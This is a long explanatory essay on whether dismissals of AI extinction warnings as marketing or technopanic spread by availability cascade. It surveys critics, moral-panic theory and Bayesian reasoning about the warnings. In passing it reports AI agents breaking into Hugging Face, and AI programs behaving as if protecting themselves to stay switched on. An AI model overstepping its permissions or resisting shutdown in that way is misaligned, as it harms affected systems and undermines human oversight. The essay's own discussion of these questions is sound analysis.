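# Dismissing AI Risk as Hype or Panic, and Whether the Dismissal Is Itself a Cascade

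## What it means for dismissal to spread by cascade

Some AI researchers and heads of AI companies warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and in the worst case kill everyone. Many people reject the warning, often in a few words. For example, someone might mention over lunch that a researcher at Anthropic, a leading AI company, puts the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10 per cent, and a colleague might answer, "That's just marketing."

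The colleague may have good grounds, such as having looked at what AI companies gained and lost after their staff spoke up. Or she may have found the phrase convincing because three friends used it that week. Her reply sounds the same either way, so the only way to tell is to ask her what would change her mind, and whether she would say the same of a retired professor with nothing to sell. If her view rests on evidence, she can point to some and should change her view when the evidence changes, but if it rests on repetition, she will mostly be able to point to other people who hold it. The same questions apply to the person who brought up the 10 per cent.

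### What the warnings claim

An extinction warning is a public claim that AI could kill all or nearly all people. A wave of them began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who was leaving Anthropic, wrote on X that the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), backed him and put the risk at more than 10 per cent within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, called that estimate "not unreasonable" on British television. The science writer Philip Ball recounts the episode in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He thinks the fear is misplaced and points out that the claims are old. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case in his 2014 book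 *Superintelligence*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made it again in 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The argument for AI risk is roughly that AI companies are trying to build systems that can do the work of AI researchers, and that such systems could then design better successors. If this produces something much more capable than people, with goals of its own, it may treat people as an obstacle and remove them. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* accepts that many in Silicon Valley sincerely believe this, but calls the percentages attached to it guesswork.

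People outside the companies worry too. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, a firmly partisan defence of the warnings, cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. Over half put the chance of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which covers more than everyone dying, at 10 per cent or more. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems, though a researcher could want that for reasons well short of extinction. Leading researchers also disagree with one another. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, says he isn't worried.

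Concern about present harms covers things AI already does, such as copying writers' work and using up water in data centres. Anyone can check it against events that have happened, whereas an extinction warning is a forecast. People who care about present harms are often impatient with extinction warnings. Richard Seymour, for example, argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that the "extinction fantasy" draws attention away from real damage. Many other possible harms fall between the two. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* gives the example of an AI system that takes over the electrical grid in the Pacific Northwest and locks everyone else out. That would be a disaster even if hardly anyone died, and a person who thinks extinction is absurd could still worry about it.

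### How a belief spreads by cascade

People often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. They tend to overestimate how common a disease is if several of their friends have it, and to underestimate it if they know nobody who does. In *The Availability Heuristic, Universities, and Jason Arday*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes an experiment in which researchers showed people a list of well-known men and women and asked which sex had more names on it. People thought the list held more of whichever sex had the more famous names.

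With AI, the shortcut could make the risk seem smaller, because nobody remembers a human extinction, or larger, because many people remember *The Terminator*. Since July 2026, they may also remember hundreds of OpenAI's software agents breaking into the website Hugging Face.

The heuristic describes how individuals think. Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran extended it to groups in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), where they combine two kinds of chain reaction.

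In an informational cascade, people adopt a belief because others appear to hold it. For example, diners choosing between two unfamiliar restaurants may pick the fuller one because they take the crowd as a sign of good food, and each then adds to the crowd. In Kuran and Sunstein's illustration, Ames appears to think a waste dump is dangerous. Barr has serious doubts but comes to agree because Ames seems to believe it. Cotton would have called the idea silly, but accepts it because there are now two believers. Douglas sees three believers and agrees without thinking further, and Entin joins because he assumes that all his friends can't be wrong. Five people now believe that the dump is dangerous, and at most one of them has looked into it. None of them has behaved irrationally, since people who know little about a subject usually do well to follow others, but this becomes a problem when those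 others were also following someone else.

In a reputational cascade, people who want approval say what they think their audience wants to hear, whatever they believe in private, and each person who does so makes it harder for the next to disagree. An employee who thinks the new office plan is a mistake praises it in the meeting because everyone before her did. Kuran calls this misstating of private views under social pressure "preference falsification." The classic evidence is Solomon Asch's experiment of the early 1950s, in which subjects had to say which of three lines matched another in length. The answer was obvious, yet when Asch's confederates unanimously gave a wrong one, many subjects went along with it. When a single confederate disagreed with the others, the conformity largely disappeared.

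The two usually occur together, and Kuran and Sunstein call the combination an availability cascade. Suppose two people at the lunch table say that the AI warnings are marketing. A third has her doubts but nods, because she doesn't want to look gullible. A fourth hears three people agree and, not knowing that one is pretending, is sincerely persuaded. Kuran and Sunstein describe this process at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside buried chemical waste, where they say an alarming belief spread. But the process doesn't require an alarming belief, and they note in a footnote that it can also quiet concern about serious dangers. A dismissive cascade is an availability cascade that spreads the belief that a danger is unreal or exaggerated.

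Dismissal doesn't need many speakers to spread. Kuran and Sunstein cite experiments in which repetition alone made a statement seem truer, so one columnist who calls AI risk "hype" every week can have some of the effect of several who each say it once.

Kuran and Sunstein call people who set out to start or steer a cascade availability entrepreneurs. They use the term for the selfish and the altruistic alike, and they think that many, perhaps most, more or less believe what they say. In their example, the American press reports each December that suicides rise over the holidays, though the suicide rate is not unusually high between Thanksgiving and New Year. Reporters get the story from suicide hotlines, which exist to save lives and also find it easiest to raise money at the end of the tax year. By this definition Coxon is an availability entrepreneur, and so is the podcaster Paris Marx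 in the essay *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*. The news site Zeteo published it the day after an essay by Soares arguing the opposite.

The theory also suggests how to tell whether a crowd's agreement comes from a cascade. Agreement alone is weak evidence of one, because people who had studied the matter separately might also agree. In an informational cascade, most believers have little first-hand knowledge, they adopt the belief one after another as the number of visible believers grows, and a small piece of news can change their minds because they had little evidence to begin with. In a reputational cascade, people say one thing in public and another in an anonymous survey or to a close friend. An observer can check for all of these signs without knowing whether AI is dangerous.

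### Four ways of turning a warning down

People use the word "dismissal" for at least four different things.

One way to dismiss a claim about AI risk is to examine it and reject it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. He also defends Coxon against people who lied about his career, and he distinguishes what Coxon can know (how staff at two AI companies think) from what lies outside his expertise. The physician Vinay Prasad, in *Is there a '10%' chance AI kills us all*, gives a biological reason for doubt, which is that a virus that killed everyone would have to be both deadlier and more contagious than existing ones, and stay that way. Natural selection tends to favour milder strains that spread faster, as Omicron did during the COVID-19 pandemic. Prasad may be wrong,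 but his argument is specific enough for a virologist to identify the error.

People also dismiss warnings about AI because of who makes them. Andrew Ng, a founder of the education companies DeepLearning.AI and Coursera, gave three motives for frightening talk about AI at a conference in New Delhi in October 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026). He said it brings publicity, persuades investors that the product is powerful, and may persuade governments to restrict free competing models. Ball (2026) goes further in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it.

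A third way to dismiss a warning about AI is to compare it to earlier warnings that came to nothing. Prasad asks whether AI will turn out like Y2K, the feared computer failure of 1 January 2000. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, recalls that Bill Gates promised in 2004 to be rid of spam within two years and that Elon Musk once promised a man on Mars within ten. Most of these examples are promises of good things, as are the medical breakthroughs that Prasad remembers hearing about but never saw. They are a reason to doubt technologists' forecasts, but they are weak evidence of how often alarms prove false.

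The last is to repeat a dismissal. Talking Points Memo describes left-leaning critics of AI "reflexively" answering the September warnings with the thought that the industry is just trying to scare people. It adds that this may be true but fits too easily with what such critics already assume. Repetition is the only case that a cascade fully explains. An observer will struggle to tell someone repeating Ng's argument from someone who has thought it through, because both will use much the same words.

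Real articles mix these. Prasad opens with the marketing argument, grants that the people warning about AI are sincere, moves on to failed prophecies and ends with virology. Jones objects to the speakers' motives and record, and says they have offered no evidence. That last complaint differs from the rest because a reader can check it.

### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Concluding that a belief is false because of how people came to hold it is called the genetic fallacy ("genetic" here means "to do with origins"). The hotlines' need for donations helps explain why the holiday suicide story spreads, but it is the suicide figures that show the story is false. Had the figures gone the other way, the story would have been true and the hotlines would have gained just as much from telling it. Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*,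 argues that extinction warnings can double as advertising, but a warning can do that whether or not it is correct.

The origin of a claim does matter when the listener has to take somebody's word for it. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a spokesman for the chemical industry who declares a waste site harmless. Most people would sensibly discount what he said. Hubinger's 10 per cent is similar in one respect. He may have arguments for it, but a listener who hears only the number has to rely on his word, and can fairly ask what he stands to gain. If he also gives the arguments, his motives matter less, since others can check the arguments.

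Discounting a warning as "just marketing", even correctly, only returns the listener to whatever she had reason to think before she heard it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she starts by giving the danger a 2 per cent chance of being real, which is odds of 1 to 49. A warning multiplies those odds by the speaker's chance of giving it if the danger were real, divided by his chance of giving it if it were not. An honest expert might be three times as likely to warn of a real danger as of an unreal one, which moves the odds to 3 to 49, or about 6 per cent. A pure salesman would give the warning either way, so the odds are multiplied by 1 and she stays at 2 per cent. She should go below 2 per cent only if she thinks he is more likely to warn when there is no danger. Kuran and Sunstein observe that some people do treat companies this way, assuming that the opposite of any corporate claim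 must be true.

Calling the dismissal a cascade doesn't refute it either, since people who say AI risk is hype could all be copying one another and still be right. Big Technology makes a similar point about people who warn of AI risk, noting that speaking out against AI companies can be good for a career but that this "doesn't invalidate the warnings".

### The main positions

Hinton, Hubinger, Soares and others warn that extinction is a real possibility and that AI companies are moving too fast. Marx, Seymour and Ng say that the industry profits from this fear. Others see another panic over a new technology, or think that AI is an ordinary technology whose faults engineers will fix as they fixed those of aeroplanes, a comparison Ng also makes. Marcus rejects the extinction scenario but takes lesser catastrophes seriously. Accelerationists want AI development to go faster, and some of them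 think public alarm is the real cascade; the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in *Availability Cascades*, calls Kuran and Sunstein's idea the most important he has met in twenty years. Others think the dismissal of AI risk spreads by conformity instead. These camps disagree on several questions, and there is evidence on each: whether AI companies gain or lose when their own people talk of extinction, how often past alarms proved false, whether AI progress stopped when sceptics said it had, whether confident reassurance has misled the public before, and whether the theory of cascades gives more reason to distrust alarm than to distrust calm.

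## The argument that AI extinction warnings are industry marketing

Richard Seymour, writing in Jacobin, and others who call the warnings marketing think they help AI companies attract investment. Seymour agrees that this looks like "a strange publicity gambit", since most companies play down the dangers of what they sell, while AI companies' staff say their product might kill everyone. But a machine that could end civilisation, the critics argue, must be very capable. In Serazio's words, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into a technology whose profits lie mostly in the future, and on this argument they will keep paying only if they think it will be able to do nearly anything.

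The warning may also make the company look responsible, and so like one that governments should consult about the rules. It may draw reporters' attention away from copied books and biased software, which the company might have to pay for now. All of this can happen without anyone lying. A researcher who is truly frightened by her own work would help the company as much as a cynical executive would, and perhaps more, because people would believe her.

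### Four separate claims

Someone who says "that's just marketing" may mean that the speakers don't believe their own warnings. Or she may mean that the warnings, sincere or not, make AI seem more powerful and valuable, that they lead governments to write rules protecting the biggest companies, or that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does today.

Any of these claims can be true when the others are false. A researcher who sincerely fears extinction may say so on television and, without intending to, lead investors to value her employer more highly. A chief executive may invent the fear and lose customers who believe him. A law that requires expensive safety tests may shut out small competitors even if everyone who asked for it was sincere. And a newspaper may drop a story about data centres to make room for one about extinction, even in a week when every AI company loses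 money.

Each claim also needs its own evidence. Private messages or an anonymous survey could show whether people mean what they say but not whether share prices are affected, and a rise in the share price would not show that anyone had lied.

### From GPT-2 to the one-sentence statement

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of text fairly convincingly. The company published a small version and held back the largest, saying people might use it to produce misleading news, spam and impersonations. It released bigger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers accused OpenAI of courting publicity. The episode is still a favourite example of a company exaggerating its product's dangers, although OpenAI was worried about misuse, not extinction. It is also consistent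 with the company being cautious about a program that turned out to be fairly harmless, because that would have produced the same headlines.

Lee Vinsel, who studies science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, named this pattern "criti-hype" in a blog post called *You're Doing It Wrong*, which Vice later discussed on a podcast about AI doom. Criti-hype is criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims and spreads them by presenting them as dangers. The idea was circulating by 2021, and people first applied it mostly to social media. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects it with the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling investors a "mind-control ray", meaning the claim that Meta's technology is astonishingly good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Facebook controls minds is therefore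 repeating the company's pitch to advertisers.

Criti-hype in this sense comes from outsiders, usually by mistake. Vinsel criticized the campaigner Tristan Harris, for example, for saying in the film *The Social Dilemma* that designers' decisions would give two billion people thoughts they hadn't intended to have. Vinsel objected that Harris had no evidence that designers could do this. When Seymour calls the warnings of Anthropic's own researchers criti-hype, he stretches the word to cover insiders, who might be creating hype deliberately rather than out of gullibility.

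By April 2023, critics were applying the argument to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt collects his remarks, including that the bad outcome would be "lights out for all of us" and that people should be glad his company was "a little bit scared". She explains them this way: "The paranoia is the marketing." She also quotes Brian Merchant of the Los Angeles Times, who wrote that "Scaring off customers isn't a concern when what you're selling is the fearsome power" of the product.

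The remarks show that Altman often talked this way, but not why. Weiss-Blatt also recalls a story Altman told in 2016, years before OpenAI had a product to sell. He said that his friends liked to discuss how the world might end, that an AI attack was one of their favourite scenarios, and that he had guns, gold and gas masks ready. He may have been promoting his new laboratory to donors and recruits even then, but he can't have taken up the subject to sell ChatGPT.

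Weiss-Blatt is harsher on people with no AI product. She thinks Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky sell the panic itself. She also points out that Elon Musk's foundation supplied 3.5 million of the 4 million euros in the 2021 budget of the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. This accusation differs from the one against Altman, because a campaigner who lives on donations has a reason to exaggerate the danger but gains nothing if OpenAI's shares go up.

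In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including Altman and Geoffrey Hinton. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* collected reactions. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the signers were in effect shouting "hold me back!", like a man in a bar who wants his friends to restrain him, though he also said that most of them "mean well".

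Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who counts some of the signers as friends, wrote the most careful version of the argument that year, in Undark. He thought most of the signers were genuinely worried. But he argued that talking about a hypothetical threat costs a company much less than reducing bias or energy use, and that businesses hearing how powerful AI is will worry about being left behind without it. He added that the "easier rules" such talk suggests would suit the industry. Calo accepted three of the four claims and mostly rejected the charge of insincerity.

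### Whether the speakers believe it

The claim that the warnings are insincere is also the first one many of the 2026 critics give up. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith in September. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* concedes that there are "plenty of true believers". Philip Ball suggests in Prospect that the technology companies have promoted the myth of their own genius so successfully that they now seem to believe it.

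The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a stronger version of the argument in *Dear AI Companies*. He asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a slick report warning that its F-150 pickup trucks might soon burst into flames. The report has an animation of burning trucks and concludes that Ford can do nothing about the problem while "less cautious" carmakers exist. Newport thinks Anthropic did much the same in June 2026 with *When AI builds itself*, a report on AI systems that improve themselves, and he calls the practice "doom trolling". He argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they must stop at once and do all they can to stop everyone else, and that otherwise they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" for the benefit of a few shareholders.

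Newport leaves out people who think that someone will build dangerous AI anyway and that the world is safer if careful people build it first. Seymour sums up this reasoning as "The risk is the justification", and says that OpenAI's founders used it in 2015, when they set out to compete with Google's DeepMind. The reasoning may be self-serving or wrong, but someone who accepts it can believe the warning and still work on AI.

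Hauser (2026), in *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, makes a related argument that AI safety advocates would accept some sacrifices if they really believed in the catastrophe. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* observes that, apart from Coxon, nearly all the technologists predicting doom have kept their jobs. These are fair observations about conduct, but people often keep doing things they believe are dangerous, as many smokers do. A refusal to make sacrifices is some evidence of disbelief, but we would also expect it from people who believe in the danger and want to keep their salaries.

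Newport himself moved away from profit as the explanation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (2026), published the day after Coxon's posts, he traced the alarm to one kind of system, software agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing such agents with "essentially zero impact" on their expected revenue. He guessed that they continue because of a "technological salvation ideology", in which superintelligent AI will either heal the world or destroy it. If he is right, the warnings are sincere, and the companies are taking the risk for reasons other than money.

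### What a warning does for the product

Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, writes that the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", so his argument doesn't depend on anyone lying. He notes that the March 2023 letter used much the same language as Coxon did, and that investors have since put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI.

In his own research, he studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. The advertisements he describes show AI organising a book club, writing a child's fan letter and helping with a eulogy. They are good evidence that companies sell AI to the public as help with chores. If fear sells AI, it presumably sells it to investors and governments, and a study of commercials can't measure their reactions.

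The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* says that the warnings excite investors. It cites J.P. Meyboom, a contributor to the magazine, who observed that AI leaders tend to raise enormous sums after issuing ominous statements. It adds that Coxon resigned shortly before a planned sale of Anthropic's shares to the public. That sale took place on 19 November 2026, the day In These Times published *The Superintelligence Racket*, in which Alberto Toscano accuses the industry of "holding us for ransom". A company that raises money every few months will do so soon after almost any statement it makes, so the timing is only suggestive. To show that fear brought in the money, Meyboom would need to compare the funding rounds that followed warnings with those that didn't.

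A warning can also help AI companies even when the person giving it wants to stop them. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, complains that campaigners who insisted human-level AI was close gave the companies "essentially free publicity". He thinks they also helped persuade the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. He suggests this is partly why Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, reacted so aggressively when Anthropic refused to let its AI be used for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. Marcus's argument, which he qualifies with a "perhaps", is close to Vinsel's original meaning.

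People who call the warnings "criti-hype" assume that the claims are inflated, which Seymour argues separately. He says a large language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Researchers may describe it as having a goal because that helps predict its behaviour, but in his view they then start treating the goal as a real cause that can produce further goals, such as staying switched on. According to Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of his essay, he explains the July attack on Hugging Face in the same way, arguing that OpenAI had given its models the tools and relaxed the restrictions, and that the programs did what people had set them up to do.

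A weakness of this argument is that a program behaving as if it were protecting itself could do harm without wanting anything, just as a thermostat heats a room whether or not it wants to. Safety depends on how such systems behave when people give them more freedom, which a definition of "goal" can't settle.

### Rules and attention

Kayser-Bril (2026) thinks AI executives divert politicians from existing harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, by talking up disasters that haven't happened. Politicians were discussing those existing harms in 2023 while they negotiated the European Union's AI Act. His article, *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that follows automated decision-making, contrasts the executives with the tobacco industry. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies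 met in New York, worried that the government might act on findings about smoking. They decided to ask for more evidence instead of attacking the findings directly, and "more research is needed" became an industry motto. Other industries copied them, he says, and even the nuclear industry always minimised its risks.

He has some evidence of an effect. American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 list the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the extinction statement. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up, and within months, he says, she was pushing to weaken much of the Act. The executives' language had clearly reached her, but it is harder to say what it changed, because ChatGPT had come out since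 the earlier documents and would have given politicians new worries anyway.

Kayser-Bril has less evidence about motive. He points out that Musk and other executives called for a pause in March 2023 and then didn't pause. He also says that Musk had used the same trick ten years earlier, when he promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to block a high-speed railway in California. He doubts that the executives planned their strategy in a secret meeting and thinks it "more likely" that they noticed the story worked and pushed ahead. He is open about the fact that he infers this from how they benefited. The comparison with tobacco doesn't settle the matter either, because the cigarette companies hid a real danger that their critics wanted them to disclose, while a company that announces a danger is disclosing it.

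Newport (2026), in *It's Time to Investigate the AI Labs*, links the warnings to a different kind of rule. He describes the summer's announcements as a "campaign" that ended with an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on slowing AI development. Newport reads the essay as a request for the government to hold back potential competitors while the leading companies stay ahead. Andrew Ng makes a similar complaint about restrictions on free models.

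Kayser-Bril thinks the warnings help companies escape regulation, while Newport thinks they help companies obtain it. Both could be right, since a company might welcome a licensing law but oppose a privacy law. Calo noticed in 2023 that Altman had signed the extinction statement and had also warned that OpenAI might leave Europe if the rules became too burdensome. But anyone who holds both views should say beforehand what result would count against them. Otherwise they could treat a strict law as evidence that the companies wanted to shut out competitors, and a weak law as evidence that the companies wanted to avoid regulation.

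The claim about distraction assumes that attention is limited. Calo grants that people could in theory worry about both present and future harms, but he says that money and attention are finite, and he reads the word "priority" in the extinction statement as an admission of this. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, replied that it would be reckless to address only one kind of harm. Seymour's list of neglected problems includes employers using the prospect of automation to hold down wages before machines can replace anyone.

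Yet The Contrarian welcomes the September alarm for getting more lawmakers to discuss regulation, even though it also thinks that talk of rogue AI lets companies avoid blame for what they are doing now. Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), published in Jacobin the day after Seymour's essay, argues that the left should take the dangers seriously too. If fear of extinction brings new people to the subject, total attention may grow, and present harms could receive more of it.

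### The examples that keep coming back

Much of the 2026 writing relies on old material or on the same few new quotations. Weiss-Blatt had used Altman's frightening remarks as "Exhibit A" in April 2023. *Popular Science* noted in May 2023 that nobody had carried out the pause proposed in the March letter, and Kayser-Bril cited the same letter as a sign of duplicity three years later. *The New Republic* and Serazio both quote Coxon's assurance that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and mention the coming share sales alongside it. *Defector* and *The Contrarian* both bring up Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who failed to help create it.

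A reader who sees the March 2023 letter cited in three essays has seen only one piece of evidence, even if the writers reused it because it was the best example available. Kayser-Bril's comparison of official documents and Serazio's study of commercials are among the few additions since 2023 that required original research.

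## The argument that fear of AI is another technology panic

One argument for dismissing AI risk is that people have always feared new technologies and usually got over it. This argument doesn't require accusing anyone of salesmanship. Socrates thought that writing would make learners forgetful, and in 1565 the scholar Conrad Gessner complained that printing bombarded people with information. Later generations worried about novels, radio, comics and video games. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* (2023), a psychology article on such complaints, observes that hardly anyone now makes them about books. A person who knows this history may treat Evan Hubinger's 10 per cent estimate as another of these fears and see no need to ask for his reasons.

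Marc Andreessen and several policy institutes have compared fear of AI to earlier panics about technology. The comparison draws on research into how fear of new technology grows and fades, most of it about children and media.

### Moral panics and technopanics

The British sociologist Stanley Cohen set out the theory of moral panic in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), which examined the alarm over two youth groups, the mods and the rockers. In his account, a panic starts when a person, group or event comes to be seen as a threat to society's values. The mass media describe the threat in exaggerated and stereotyped terms, editors, bishops and politicians condemn it, and experts offer diagnoses and cures. The panic may then fade or leave new laws behind. The "folk devils" are the people blamed, who usually have little power.

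Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, applies the theory to technology in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013). He defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to new media or technologies, especially when young people use them. He thinks technopanics depend on "threat inflation", a term from foreign policy research. The political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall use it for elites' attempts to create more concern than "a disinterested analysis would justify".

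Thierer gives six reasons why fear of new technology spreads so easily. Older people distrust what the young enjoy. They also remember their own youth too fondly. Bad news attracts readers. Campaigners and companies can benefit from fear, as when firms that sold age-verification software urged lawmakers to require it during a scare about predators on social networks. Intellectuals look down on popular tastes. And people tend to think the media influence others more than themselves, which psychologists call the third-person effect.

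All of these could accompany a true alarm as well as produce a false one. "Technopanic" usually means fear out of proportion to the harm, so calling a fear a technopanic requires knowing how large the harm is. That can be easy in hindsight. When AOL and Time Warner announced their merger in 2000, one columnist warned of "new totalitarianisms", but by January 2003 the company had reported losses of $99 billion. Nobody can yet judge machines more capable than people in hindsight. A critic who calls the fear of them a technopanic is therefore assuming that the danger is small, which is the point in dispute, unless he gives a separate reason to think so.

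### Comic books in the 1950s

In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published a book arguing that "chronic stimulation, temptation and seduction" by comics contributed to the maladjustment of many American children. Juvenile delinquency had been rising, and he offered a cause that parents could find in their own homes. The sociologist C. Wright Mills praised the book in the New York Times as a service to the public.

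Wertham also argued against waiting for better evidence. He compared children to plants and said that a good gardener who finds a pest sprays the whole field instead of examining each sick plant.

Politicians took up the cause that year. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the Cambridge psychologist Amy Orben says Senator Estes Kefauver made a name for himself by leading a congressional investigation. She says Wertham's work was instrumental in getting laws passed to restrict comics. Supporters hoped the laws would make teenagers less aggressive, but teenage aggression remained a problem, and people have since blamed it on television, video games, song lyrics and YouTube. In 2012, Carol Tilley criticized Wertham's research methods.

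Aggression persisted after the laws restricting comics, which counts against the hope that such laws would solve the problem. This doesn't prove that comics were harmless, since aggression has many causes and might have been worse without the laws. Orben suggests that people were drawn to blaming comics because the other possible causes would have been much harder to deal with.

### Why the evidence comes too late

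Orben begins with a scare from 1941, when the paediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. She wrote that many of them took in these dramas "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". The number of radios Americans owned had risen from 1.5 million in 1923 to 44 million by 1940. Orben remarks that many parents today would be delighted if their children put down their phones and listened to a radio play.

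She thinks such scares follow a four-stage cycle, and she names it after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push a boulder uphill forever.

**Panic creation.** As a new technology spreads and takes up more of children's time, people connect it with whatever already worries them about the young, such as crime in the 1950s or depression now. They do this because many people assume that technology drives social change and that nobody can steer it. In one survey, 53 per cent of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that cannot be stopped.

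**Political outsourcing.** Politicians gain by defending children against a powerful industry, which is easier than dealing with inequality or cuts to health care. But they need something to tell the public, so they pay scientists to find out whether the technology is harmful. The researchers get money, prestige and attention in return. Orben cites some critics who think that science funded this way has to keep up a sense of crisis to justify itself.

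**Wheel reinvention.** The researchers start almost from nothing because they have no general theory for applying the work on radio to television. They first ask whether the technology in general harms children in general. Over the years they learn to ask which children are affected, by which programmes, and what the children use them for. By 1941, one researcher was already studying whether the effects of radio depended on a child's age. When another technology arrives, a new group of researchers goes back to the crude question.

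The evidence isn't ready when politicians need it. Orben draws on David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that people can't foresee what a technology will do while it is still easy to change. By the time they can see its bad effects, so much else depends on it that controlling it is slow and expensive. The public eventually stops worrying about the technology because a newer one has come along, and a new panic begins.

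A panic can therefore end without anyone showing that it was mistaken. Parents stopped worrying about radio when television arrived, and they would have done so whether or not radio had harmed their children. So the fact that a fear faded is weaker evidence against it than it seems.

Orben writes mainly about media and young people. She doesn't claim that every past fear was false, or that governments should ignore the next one. She thinks someone will eventually invent a harmful technology, and she wants researchers to be able to spot it quickly. She discusses a proposal for a "science court", in which experts would recommend policies before the evidence was complete and others would check the results. She also rejects the opposite extreme, Wertham's policy of spraying the whole field, because it could block useful inventions.

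Amy Orben's article is at least as critical of slow and repetitive research as it is of frightened parents, but people who cite her sometimes leave this out. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American policy institute, introduced its podcast with her, *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), by describing "generations of fear mongers".

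### Violent video games

Video games are a better test of the panic argument than comics because psychologists have studied them for decades, though the psychologists still disagree about their effects. Brad Bushman and Craig Anderson argued in 2002 that violent games make players more aggressive, while Christopher Ferguson has long doubted that the games do much harm.

In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, a paper for the Center for Data Innovation, Grady and Castro (2023) report that studies find violent games have average effects of 0.4 to 3.2 per cent on minor aggressive behaviour. They don't say what these are percentages of, but psychologists usually give such figures as shares of variation. On that reading, they correspond to correlations of about 0.06 to 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At the top of the range, violent games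 would account for only about a thirtieth of the differences in minor aggression between players.

The figures come from a 2017 article by Ferguson and Patrick Markey, and researchers who disagree with them might choose different studies. A small average effect can also hide a larger effect on a few people. Ferguson wrote in 2008 that violent games don't affect most children but may put those with existing problems at risk.

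Still, if the figures are roughly right, the public fear was far greater than the harm, and people who call it a panic can cite measurements. Researchers could measure the harm because millions of children had played the games and gone on with their lives, but nobody could study human extinction this way.

### The Tech Panic Cycle

Grady and Castro use a different cycle, which Castro and Alan McQuinn first set out in 2015 to describe fears about privacy. Unlike Orben's, it mainly describes how public fear rises and falls. In "Trusting Beginnings", few people know about or fear an invention. In "Rising Panic", campaigners, journalists, politicians and threatened industries spread alarm until it reaches a "height of hysteria". In "Deflating Fears", the public uses the invention and finds it useful. By "Moving On", the people who spread the alarm have turned to other worries.

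People who consider fear of AI another technology panic cite earlier examples. In 1878 the New York Times suggested that the phonograph would make people afraid to speak freely at home. Newspapers in the 1920s blamed jazz, which had spread on records, for suicide and murder, and in 1927 a physician in Heidelberg blamed the jazz age for tooth decay.

In May 2023 Grady and Castro placed generative AI, which produces text, images or music on request, in the Rising Panic stage of the cycle. They cited Italy's ban on ChatGPT, proposals in the European Parliament to treat such systems as high-risk, and the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They advised governments to put off any new law aimed at generative AI until the cycle reached its last stage.

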